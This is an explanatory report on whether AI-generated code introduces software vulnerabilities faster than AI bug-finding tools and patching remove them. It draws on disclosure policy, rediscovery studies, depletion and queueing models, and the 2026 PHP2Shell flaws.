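# Does AI-written code add vulnerabilities faster than AI tools use them up?

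## How vulnerabilities enter and leave software

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone break its security, such as by reading another user's data or running commands on a machine they do not own. Many programming mistakes have no such effect and are ordinary bugs. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, called it widely accepted that any moderately complex system has vulnerabilities. A latent vulnerability is one that is in the code but that nobody is known to have found.

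Language models write a growing share of new software, and some of what they write is insecure. Other AI tools search software for flaws, either for defenders who want to repair them or for attackers who want to exploit them. Whether AI adds flaws faster than these tools use them up is an empirical question, but it needs careful framing because a flaw may involve many people before it is gone, including a researcher, a maintainer (who judges reports and issues fixes for the project), a distributor and millions of users.

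### One flaw from start to finish

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical vulnerabilities, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without a login run code on a web server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the vulnerabilities were more than ten years old, so people wrote them well before language models wrote much code.

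Developers mostly introduce flaws while adding features, according to a study of large systems by Iannone and colleagues, cited in *An Empirical Study on Virtual Reality Software Security Weaknesses* (2025). The process is much the same with an AI coding tool. The model drafts the code, a person or a second model may review it, and the project releases it. Attackers can exploit a flaw once the code is released, so *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, measures a flaw's exploitable life from that release until an affected user installs the patch.

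The PHP flaws stayed latent until 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of one of them, but little happened next. Whittaker says researchers thought nobody could exploit what they had seen. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, blamed slow decisions by consensus and a shortage of specialists, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Both explanations may be true. David's *Check Your PHP Version* (2026) reports that AI-assisted research proved how serious the problem was in August 2026. In this case, AI showed that a neglected bug was a vulnerability. Elsewhere, AI tools also find the bugs. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year.

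Once someone reports a suspected vulnerability, a person has to judge the report. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes how a member of PHP's security team reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. AI has added to this work. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) reports an influx of submissions as AI tools spread. Many of them describe problems outside PHP's definition of a vulnerability but still take maintainers' time, and the PHP Foundation hired extra help to work through them.

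The maintainers released their fix on 21 October in four new versions, listed in the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). AI models can also draft repairs, and some AI companies now send a proposed patch along with a report. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), an essay for CSO, the security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that models will repair flaws as easily as they find them, arguing that a patch often requires wider testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that PHP's first fix was incomplete and that the project had to patch PHP2Shell again in November.

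Even a complete fix protects nobody until users install it. Willis describes two delays. A company that builds a product from other people's components must add the repaired component to its product before customers can download the update. Many PHP servers were running outdated versions when the fix came out, and the first attack attempts had begun on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The feared wave of break-ins did not follow in the first days, although some attacks worked, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

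### Disclosure, CVE records and severity ratings

The PHP researchers told the maintainers first and the public later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately and allows a fixed period, usually 90 days, for a fix before publishing the details. This period is getting shorter. Project Zero will cut its own from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. Both organisations give rediscovery, where two parties find the same flaw independently, as a reason. Ninety days made sense when a finder could expect nobody else to find the flaw for months.

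Disclosure usually produces a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, an entry in a public catalogue that gives each flaw its own number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Organisations authorised under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, many of them software vendors, assign the numbers. They reserve a number when they accept a report or confirm a flaw, and publish the record at disclosure, usually along with a fix (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). The catalogue is the main source for counting vulnerabilities, and its 2026 total is already more than double the 2025 total, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026) in *Bugmageddon?*.

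A severity rating scores a flaw out of 10, based partly on the damage it could do to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The PHP flaws scored 9.2. Vendors use the scores to decide what to repair first, but Silvanovich points out that severity affects only what happens to users if attackers find a flaw, not how likely attackers are to find it.

### The accounting

Call the number of unfixed vulnerabilities in a body of software, latent or known, its stock. Over any period,

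change in stock = flaws introduced − flaws removed.

This is bookkeeping and holds whatever one believes about AI. It becomes more useful once the stock is split into its latent part, U, and its backlog, B, the flaws that someone has reported and nobody has yet fixed. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, writes the change in the latent part as

dU/dt = η − d − χ

where η is the introduction rate, d is the discovery rate, and χ covers flaws that disappear without anyone reporting them, because developers rewrote the code or retired the system. If every find is genuine and enters the backlog, the backlog grows by d and shrinks by the repair rate r:

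dB/dt = d − r

Adding the two lines gives the change in the whole stock, S = U + B:

dS/dt = η − χ − r

The discovery rate cancels out because finding a flaw moves it from the undiscovered part of the stock to the known part without changing the total.

Suppose a program starts the year with 190 latent flaws and a backlog of 10 that are known but unfixed (the numbers are invented). During the year, 50 new flaws enter, researchers find 80, and maintainers fix 45. The total stock rises from 200 to 205, because the backlog grows from 10 to 45 while latent flaws fall from 190 to 160. Counting only the latent flaws would make this look like rapid depletion.

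PHP also shows where the simple version fails. The 2024 finding was real, but it was not recognised as such or fixed promptly. Faghani's full model allows for findings that never join the repair queue. A count that drops these findings once someone has reviewed them will understate the stock of vulnerabilities.

Introductions can be broken down as well:

η = code written per year × flaws per unit of code × share of flaws that survive review

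Suppose developers write a million lines of code a year with one flaw in every 5,000 lines, and 40% of the flaws get past review and testing into the release. That makes 80 new vulnerabilities a year. If AI tools double the volume of code and nothing else changes, the total rises to 160. To keep it at 80, either the flaw rate or the surviving share would have to halve. So even if a test shows that a model writes safer code than a person, the model may not lower η, because it may also lead people to produce far more code. The factors can also affect one another, since reviewers with twice as much code to read may let a larger share of the flaws through.

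AI discovery tools affect this arithmetic in two places. Running one before release lowers the share of flaws that survive to enter the stock. Running the same tool on software already in use raises d and gives maintainers more work. Schneier's hopeful case rests largely on the first use, with AI checking as a normal part of writing software, so that new code ships without easily findable flaws. He is much less confident about older software, especially connected devices with no security team, where r is close to zero however good the tools become.

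Patches are new code, so repair contributes to η as well as to r. Hendrix and Faler note a run of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and elsewhere that press reports linked to hurried patching. The outages are a sign that some of those changes had little testing, although an outage is not itself a vulnerability.

### Two meanings of "using up"

People who say that AI will use up the supply of vulnerabilities usually mean that defenders will do so. To use up a flaw, defenders must find it, write a fix that works and install the fix on every affected machine. The flaw is then useless on those machines, even to attackers who had already found it. Mosk concludes that a defender gains from finding a flaw only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. If attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, defenders may fix thousands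 that no attacker would ever have found. The more common rediscovery is, the more likely each fix is to remove a flaw that an attacker has or soon will have. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising as models improve, which makes fixes more useful and a long backlog of unfixed flaws more dangerous.

Attackers use up flaws only in a looser sense. The mistake stays in the code after an attack and can be used against other targets, so the stock of flaws shrinks only when someone notices the mistake and it is repaired. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) recounts a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before their public disclosure. The secret attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. The sample is small and old, but it shows how long attackers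 can use a flaw that still counts as latent by any public measure. The danger continues after such an attack is detected. Mosk cites a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, between detection and a patch.

How quickly attackers reveal the flaws they hold depends on how they use them. Schneier expects those who hold rare flaws to use them either sparingly, to avoid detection, or quickly and on a large scale, to profit before a patch arrives. Sparing use leads to few repairs. A mass attack eventually leads to a repair, but only after victims have been harmed.

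### What one can count

Which flow is larger can therefore depend on what is counted, even for the same program in the same year, because each kind of evidence covers only part of the life cycle. In the invented example above, 50 vulnerabilities were introduced and 80 were found, but only 45 were fixed. Counting only installed fixes would make the balance look worse still, since some users never update. Counting exploited flaws could make it look better or worse, depending on which flaws attackers know about and think worth using.

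| Step | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written and released | Controlled tests of AI-written code; inspection of code in real projects | Review before release, in most tests; flaws the inspectors do not recognise, in real projects |
| Found | Controlled tests of AI discovery tools; public disclosure records | Finds that attackers keep secret |
| Reported and fixed | Disclosure records; histories of single projects; patch dates | Fixes that left no dated public trace |
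| Fix installed | Data on software in use | Machines that outsiders cannot see |
| Exploited | Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities; decoy servers that record attacks | Attacks that nobody has noticed |

Economic models and expert forecasts connect these steps, using assumptions where nobody has measurements. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected every dated public statement they could find about 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the public disclosure of 98% of them, but a patch for only 15.7%. They found discovery dates for just under 10%, and more than half of those fell after the public disclosure because they recorded when a distributor learned of the flaw, not when someone first found it. They could not determine when the vendor received the report for any of the flaws. They also could not date when a flaw entered the code, because the records list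 affected versions without dates, and installation dates are private to each organisation.

Exploited flaws are a small and unusual subset of vulnerabilities, and busy open-source projects with public code histories have better records. Still, the public record captures disclosure best, and disclosure does not itself change the stock of vulnerabilities. The stock depends on how many are introduced and removed, which has to be estimated from other evidence.

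## Models in which finding flaws uses up a fixed supply

The simplest model of the stock leaves out new flaws altogether. Take one release of a program and suppose that nobody changes its code except to repair it. The release has a fixed pool of latent flaws, U, and people search it at a steady pace. If every flaw has the same chance λ (the Greek letter lambda) of coming to light in any given month, the number still latent after t months is

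U(t) = U(0) · e^(−λt)

This is the earlier equation for the latent stock, with η and χ at zero and the discovery rate d equal to λU. Finds come quickly while many flaws are left and slow down as the pool empties. As in radioactive decay, the pool has a half-life, the time it takes to find half the flaws, of about 0.69 divided by λ.

Suppose a release has 500 latent flaws and λ is 2% a month (the numbers are invented). Searchers find about 10 flaws in the first month and half of the 500 in about 35 months. If AI tools make discovery ten times faster, so that λ is 20%, searchers find about 90 flaws in the first month and half of the 500 in about 3.5 months. After a year, 45 flaws are left, compared with 393 under the slower search.

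The fast search finds more new flaws per month than the slow one at first, but fewer after about 13 months, because so few remain. Depletion therefore begins with a surge of reports. A surge would also occur if the supply were practically unlimited and more people had started looking. Only a later fall in finds can distinguish the two cases, and only if people are still searching as hard as before.

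The same λ also determines how often flaws are rediscovered. If one party finds a flaw and keeps it secret, the chance that somebody else finds it within t months is 1 − e^(−λt). Over a year, that chance is 21% if λ is 2% a month and 91% if λ is 20% a month. In this model, fast depletion and frequent rediscovery go together, so evidence about one is indirect evidence about the other. An early debate over whether anyone should look for flaws at all depended on this link.

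### Rescorla's case against disclosure

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) compares two histories of the same flaw. In one, a well-meaning researcher finds it first and tells the vendor, which publishes the flaw and the fix together. Attackers then learn of the flaw and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix, causing damage C_pub. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly, causing damage C_priv, until somebody notices and the vendor publishes the flaw and the fix. Attacks after publication then add C_pub, for a total of C_priv + C_pub.

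A researcher who has just found a flaw can disclose it, in which case society pays C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody ever finds the flaw again, and C_priv + C_pub if an attacker does. Writing p for the probability of rediscovery, and assuming the worst case in which every rediscoverer is an attacker, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks cost 100 and secret ones cost 25, p has to be above 80%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to cost less because heavy use of a secret flaw alerts its victims, and he quoted an estimate that such flaws leak within about a month. The 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş found an average of 312 days of secret use, which suggests that a month was far too short. A larger C_priv makes disclosure look better, though p still has to be substantial.

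To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that searchers find flaws in random order. The chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is then at most the share of all flaws found during the software's life. If the software has far more flaws than people ever find, p is close to zero, and disclosure mostly tells attackers about flaws they would never have found themselves. If searchers are using up the supply, p is larger and the rate of new finds should be falling, so Rescorla looked for a decline in that rate.

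The data came from the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. Rescorla kept only programs with at least 20 flaws and dated each flaw from the release of the earliest affected version, which left 1,391 flaws. Four releases had enough flaws to study separately: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None had a statistically reliable downward trend. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group had a clear decline.

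Rescorla then pooled all the flaws, although this exaggerates depletion. The data stop in 2003, so they cannot include a five-year-old flaw in a program released in 2000, and flaws in the pooled data look younger at discovery than they really are. Even with this bias, the best estimate of the half-life was about 2.5 years. Depletion was slightly slower when the data included only severe flaws.

Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than evidence that the rate was constant. The curve for FreeBSD has an estimated half-life of about two years, and the one for Red Hat a little less, but the margins of error are too wide to reliably distinguish either from no decline. With only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat, this test could easily have missed real depletion.

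Even slow depletion was not enough to justify disclosure in Rescorla's calculation, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. If attackers eventually find every flaw and future harm is discounted by 3% a year, the expected harm from staying silent is 89% of the harm if an attacker found the flaw today. At 12% a year, it is 66%. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if an attacker finding the flaw first would do at least 12% more harm than a researcher finding it first, or 52% more at the higher discount rate.

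This argument concerns flaws in released software whose fixes attackers can see. Rescorla accepted that the answer could change if vendors fixed flaws without revealing them, and that faster patching would lower C_pub. A flaw caught before release has no C_pub, so the argument is not a reason to avoid running AI tools on new code before it ships.

### Following old code in OpenBSD

ICAT's dates were poor because people who report a flaw often test only recent versions, which can make an old flaw look new, and because some entries appeared weeks or months late. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied the same question in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first and whose full history of code changes is public. They merged five sources of flaw reports covering seven and a half years from May 1998, and traced each of 140 flaws back through the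 source code to the release that introduced it.

Of those flaws, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3, the earliest release in the study. About 61% of the code in the final release was also unchanged from version 2.3, so the old code's share of the flaws roughly matched its share of the code. These 87 flaws are the closest example in the literature to the formula's fixed pool, since nobody can add a flaw to code written before 1998.

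Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The trend became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, which may help explain why Rescorla did not detect one in about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat. OpenBSD's old flaws were being depleted, but slowly. Half of the 87 flaws took more than 2.6 years to find, and the true median must be longer because it would include flaws that nobody had yet found.

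The exponential formula did not fit. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models of how the gaps between finds should grow, and only one passed their tests. In that model, the rate of finds falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, from one every 20 days at the start of the study to one every 42 days at the end. They estimated from this model that searchers had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 flaws unfound.

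But estimates of how many flaws are left have a poor record. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment fitted models to 39 flaws found in OpenBSD 2.2 over 30 months. One model estimated that about 4 flaws remained, and another estimated about 11. The later study drew on more sources and began with the next release, six months afterwards. It counted 87 flaws in almost the same code. Ozment added a note to the earlier paper saying that depletion started later and ran more slowly than the paper had predicted. A claim today that a project has only a few flaws left is the same kind of estimate.

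In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied a longer record, following OpenBSD to 2020 and adding nine years of the Firefox browser. Flaws per million lines of code fell over time in both, but in newly written code the rate rose and fell from release to release with no clear improvement. The gains therefore seem to have come mostly from removing inherited flaws. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the newest releases look cleaner than they are because people have had less time to search them, so part of the measured decline is not real.

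Shi and colleagues found that the median flaw lasted 477 days from release to patch in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox. A tenth of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than seven years. Their OpenBSD median is about half the 2.6 years that Ozment and Schechter found, but the two teams dated flaws differently. When a patch touched lines of different ages, Shi and colleagues dated the flaw from the most recent change, which makes flaws look younger. Ozment and Schechter used the earliest plausible date, and their figure covers only the oldest code.

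A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were searching OpenBSD, or how skilled they were. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and smaller numbers for two Apache projects. For Mozilla and one of the Apache projects, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. When fixes fell, the cause may have been fewer flaws to fix or fewer people fixing them. AI tools make a fall in reports even harder to interpret, because a new model can change the amount of searching almost overnight.

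### How often two parties find the same flaw

The rate of rediscovery is another way to estimate how fast the supply of flaws is shrinking. If Rescorla was right that the supply is enormous, two people should hardly ever find the same flaw.

To test this, Ozment went through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, in which Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. He checked the finders' own reports and wrote to them, and confirmed that at least two finders had worked independently on 14 of these flaws, or 7.7%. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every later finder, and nobody could get credit for finding a flaw again once its patch was out.

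In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) assembled a much larger collection, with more than 2,600 flaws from several vendors. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, uses data on 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The data came from a private group, called BUSBY in the report, that knew of the underlying flaws between 2002 and 2016 and had mostly kept them secret. Ablon and Bogart could therefore check which of these flaws outsiders had since found and made public. Outsiders did so for 5.8% of the flaws in a typical year and less than 1% in a typical 90 days.

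| Study | Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | A second outsider reports the flaw before the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 from several vendors | More than one party independently finds the flaw | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 exploits from a private group | An outsider finds the flaw and makes it public | 5.8% a year |

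The percentages are hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time and different groups of searchers. The overlap in the RAND data rises to 40% if one treats all 14 years as a single period. Ozment's figure covers the time Microsoft took to produce each patch, which ranged from 43 days to more than two years for the rediscovered flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build secret exploits and people who report flaws publicly look for different flaws and use different methods. If so, their low figure describes how often two separate communities find the same flaw, and rediscovery within either community could be much more common.

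Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came in the first month after the original disclosure. The exponential formula does not predict this clustering, because under it a flaw is as likely to be found in the tenth month as in the first. A new technique or a newly popular target may lead several people to examine the same code at once. Rediscoveries may also drop off after the first month because nobody can report a flaw as new once it has been fixed.

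The RAND data fit the formula better. Ablon and Bogart found that a constant risk of discovery described the survival of their exploits reasonably well, with an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. A constant risk with that average means that about 13% of flaws are discovered each year, more than double the 5.8% overlap. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, because the survival estimate uses only 127 of the exploits and excludes those for unmaintained products. Such a pool would lose half its flaws in about five years at the higher rate and in about twelve at the lower rate.

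About 10% of the 207 exploits stopped working, at least in current versions of the software, because developers had rewritten the code and the flaw disappeared without anyone publicly identifying it. These flaws are examples of χ, the flaws that leave the stock without a report. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that code changes disabled most of their exploits, but in the data, security patches disabled about three times as many as code changes did.

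### Sparse or dense

Overlap between searchers can give a rough estimate of how many flaws a program contains. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 of them are the same, the second team has found half of what the first team found, and presumably about half of everything, so the total is about 200. If only 5 are the same, the total is about 2,000. When a program has few flaws, each repair removes a noticeable part of what attackers might find, but when it has many, an attacker who loses one flaw can look for another.

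Ablon and Bogart were cautious about interpreting their own low overlap this way, since it could mean that flaws are dense, very hard to find, or both. Overlap also depends on method. Two teams that search differently will find few of the same flaws even if the pool is small, and two that use the same method may find mostly the same flaws even if it is huge. Rediscovery rates therefore cannot show how dense flaws are unless one also knows how the searchers worked.

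A dense pool is also bad for defenders in another way. Rescorla summarises an argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson that a large number of flaws, each with a low chance of discovery, favours the attacker, who needs only one flaw while the defender has to find them all. Ten times more searching on both sides does not remove this advantage, but it makes a flaw found by one side more likely to have been found by the other.

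### When many people run the same tool

In 2005 Ozment listed similar tools first among the reasons why two people find the same flaw. The list also included new types of flaw and new types of target, which lead many people to search for the same thing. Between August and October 2004, for instance, 22 flaws in image-processing libraries became public. In a later paper, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment argued that most models of discovery were theoretically unsound, particularly because they treated each discovery as independent of the others.

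Many people searching with a few AI models is an extreme case of this. Suppose five tools can each find 30% of the flaws in a program. Together they find about 83% if their findings are statistically independent, but only 30% if they all find the same flaws, in which case the maintainer receives five reports of each. Real tools will fall in between. The number of reports is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of depletion until someone removes the duplicates.

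There is some evidence from 2026 that separate searches find the same flaws. OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified vulnerable code corresponding to four of the six flaws fixed in a later release of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. Six flaws in one program are too small a sample to establish a general rate of 67%, but the result is far above the overall rates of about 6% to 13% in the older studies, and it fits Anthropic's report that rediscovery is rising.

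If overlap is high, Rescorla's case is much weaker. Raising λ from 2% to 20% a month in the first example lifted the chance of rediscovery within a year from 21% to 91%. With the costs used above, disclosure was worthwhile only if that chance was more than 80%, so a researcher should keep quiet about the flaw at the lower rate but disclose it at the higher one. But similar tools may all stop finding new flaws at the same point, leaving a large part of the pool unfound.

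### Easy flaws go first

The formula's least realistic assumption is probably that every flaw has the same chance of discovery. Suppose that 100 of the 500 flaws are easy, with a 20% chance of discovery each month, and the other 400 are hard, with a 0.5% chance. Searchers find about 20 flaws in the first month, but only three or four a month a year later. Someone who fitted the exponential formula to that decline would conclude that about 26 flaws were left, when there would actually be 386, nearly all of them hard.

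A new tool then arrives that finds the hard flaws as readily as the old one found the easy ones. Searchers find about 70 in the next month, and the project seems to have become much less secure even though nobody has added code. This could explain Project Zero's jump from a few finds a year to several a week in software that people had already searched for years.

Brady, Anderson and Ball argued in 1999, in work that Rescorla summarises, that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. The curve that fitted OpenBSD is similar. Far enough along it, each doubling of the total search time yields about the same number of new flaws, so finding them at a steady rate takes more and more work. Cheaper searching can allow a few more doublings without coming much closer to finding all the flaws.

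OpenBSD's history shows that even an extensive search can leave flaws to be found. Its developers audited the code before version 2.2 and quietly repaired many flaws. The 87 flaws in Ozment and Schechter's study are therefore only those that survived the audit and were found later. Similarly, Rescorla notes that after developers audited OpenSSH, the same project's program for logging in to other computers, flaws from the code it was based on still turned up.

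This makes a falling number of finds ambiguous when everyone uses the same method. A better test of depletion would be to take code that one kind of tool has searched until it finds almost nothing, then search it with a tool that works differently. If the second tool also finds little, few flaws may remain. If it finds hundreds, the first tool had used up only the flaws it could detect.

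## Models in which new flaws keep arriving and repair is limited

A model with a fixed pool of flaws suits an old release that changes only when someone repairs it. Most software in use keeps changing, and each change can add flaws while people are still looking for the old ones. Each discovery also adds work for maintainers, who have limited time. Several recent models therefore use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, in which flaws arrive like customers and maintainers serve them at a limited rate.

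### A pool that refills and a queue for repairs

Faghani models a company that runs many connected computer systems. The latent flaws in each system follow the earlier equation, dU/dt = η − d − χ. The discovery rate is

d = k × λ × U

As in the fixed-pool formula, λ is the share of latent flaws that ordinary searching finds in a month. AI multiplies the search speed by a new factor, k, so k = 1 means no speed-up.

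Only some findings need repair. Faghani calls the actionable share θ (theta), so θ × d findings join the backlog B each month. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a 2026 economic analysis of AI bug-finding, similarly separates candidate reports from the vulnerabilities that maintainers accept as genuine. If maintainers accept 10 of a tool's 100 reports, θ is 10%.

Maintainers can fix at most μ (mu) flaws a month, which is their repair capacity. The backlog then changes by

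dB/dt = θ × d − r

where the repair rate r equals μ when there is enough work to keep the maintainers busy, and is lower when there is not.

Over a few weeks the latent pool hardly changes, and the backlog stays under control only if θkλU is less than μ. A large enough k will break this condition in any program with many latent flaws. Over several years the pool does change. Fast searching shrinks it, which leaves less to find, until discoveries only keep pace with the new flaws coming in. If the rates are constant, the long-run condition is

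θ × (η − χ) < μ

The speed-up k determines how large the first wave of findings is and how many flaws stay latent, but it doesn't affect whether maintainers can eventually keep up. That depends on how fast new flaws enter and how fast people can fix them.

### A worked example

An example program starts with 500 latent flaws, and developers add 10 a month. Searchers find 2% of the latent flaws each month, and every flaw they find is actionable (θ = 1). No flaws disappear through rewriting (χ = 0), and maintainers can fix up to 30 a month. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

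Without AI, searchers find 2% of the 500 flaws in the pool each month. That is 10 flaws, as many as developers add, so the pool stays at 500. Maintainers can fix 30 a month, so they use only a third of their capacity. A backlog would form if discovery became more than three times faster, as it would with an AI tool that made it ten times faster.

| Months after the tool arrives | Latent flaws | Finds per month | Backlog | Total stock |
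|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| 3 | 297 | 59 | 143 | 440 |
| 7.5 | 150 | 30 | 200 | 350 |
| 12 | 91 | 18 | 169 | 260 |
| 22 | 56 | 11 | 4 | 60 |

The number of flaws found each month jumps from 10 to 100, then falls back towards 10. The backlog of found but unrepaired flaws peaks at about 200 after seven and a half months, when monthly finds have dropped to the repair capacity of 30, and clears after about 22 months. Latent flaws settle at 50, a tenth of the original number. The total number of unrepaired flaws, latent and found, falls from the first month, even while the backlog is growing, because the tool finds enough flaws for maintainers to use repair capacity that was idle.

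Now suppose AI coding tools have raised the introduction rate from 10 to 40 flaws a month. The same discovery tool reduces latent flaws to 200, at which point it finds 40 a month. Maintainers still fix 30 a month, so the backlog keeps growing by 10 a month and reaches about 900 after five years. A faster discovery tool would leave fewer flaws latent, but the total number of unfixed flaws would grow just as fast.

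Slow searching would hide this problem for years. If 2% of latent flaws were found each month, finds would not exceed 30 a month for about four and a half years. Maintainers would have no backlog until then and might think the project was in good order, even as latent flaws tripled to 1,500. An AI discovery tool adopted at that point would seem to cause a crisis that had been building since the introduction rate rose.

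### From backlog to break-ins

Faghani also simulates how a backlog affects a company. Unfixed flaws make a system easier to break into directly, and easier to reach from a neighbouring system that attackers already control. When staff receive more findings than they can assess, some serious flaws wait behind minor ones. AI also shortens the time attackers need to write an exploit. If a repair takes 30 days, cutting that time from 20 days to 5 gives attackers 25 days to use the exploit instead of 10.

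The simulated company has 260 systems and runs for 70 time steps, with k set at seven values from 1 to 10. Faghani repeated each setting 24 times on three kinds of network: one with random links, one with mostly local links and a few shortcuts, and one where a few hubs have most of the links. Backlogs and break-ins rose with k, and break-ins were more widespread in the second and third networks, where attackers can reach most systems in a few moves.

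Faghani then tried two remedies on the hub network with k at 8, averaging the results over 32 runs. One doubled repair capacity, and the other, segmentation (restricting the connections between systems), weakened every link by 60%.

| Remedy | Backlog per system | Risk (compromised systems, weighted by importance) | Cascade size | Steps until 20% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 | 2.41 |
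| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 | 2.38 |

Faghani claims in the abstract that segmentation can reduce the spread of break-ins more than faster repair in networks with hubs. In these results, however, doubled repair gave lower risk and a smaller cascade than segmentation, and attackers took longer to reach a fifth of the company. The cascade size was 0.838 with neither remedy, so segmentation alone achieved little. Adding segmentation to doubled repair lowered risk only from 0.657 to 0.623.

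The formulas suggest that this is because doubled repair protects systems from attack by their neighbours nearly as well as segmentation does, and also makes direct break-ins less likely, which segmentation does not. A system with backlog B has a susceptibility to attack from its neighbours of 1 − e^(−0.55B). At the average backlogs in the table, doubled repair lowers that susceptibility by about 57%, close to the 60% by which segmentation weakens the links.

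Other settings could reverse the ranking. Faghani calls the study synthetic and did not fit its parameters to data from any company. Attackers in the simulation compromise a fifth of the company within about two of the 70 steps, and the update rule never lets a compromised system recover. The results therefore mostly describe a very fast attack and provide little evidence about whether years of searching can use up a company's flaws.

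### Attackers search too

Attackers hardly appear in the backlog equation, although they can use the same tools to find flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when both sides search harder. They counted the flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, often called zero days. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is

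A × (N − D) / N

The second part is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the two sides find flaws independently, that the number each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until it has found them all, and that no new flaws enter during the search.

Suppose a program has 500 flaws and two sides search it equally hard. If each finds 50, the attacker expects 45 zero days, because the defender will have found only 5 of the attacker's 50. If each finds 250, the attacker expects 125. If each finds 450, the number falls back to 45, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In this model, doubling both sides' effort raises the number of zero days if each was finding less than a third of the flaws, and lowers it if each was finding more.

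Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Rescorla's pessimism about searching fits the low end of this curve. The low overlap in RAND's data would also put both sides well below a third. AI could push them past the turning point. If it also leads both sides to the same flaws, the defender benefits sooner. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might well overlap more than people do in the flaws they find. In the extreme case, where equal effort turns up identical flaws, the attacker has no zero days.

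*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, an informal post on the LessWrong forum, applies similar reasoning to current AI. It predicts that a move from sparse to dense sampling of flaws will eventually favour defenders, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches reach users slowly.

The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, which is a serious problem when patching is slow. Suppose each side has found 450 of the 500 flaws but maintainers have fixed only 200. If the attacker knows 90% of the 300 unfixed flaws, it can use 270, compared with 45 under the formula. Garfinkel and Dafoe do say that the long-run case for defence requires defenders to find most flaws and to outpace the introduction of new ones. In Faghani's model, defenders must also repair flaws faster than new ones enter.

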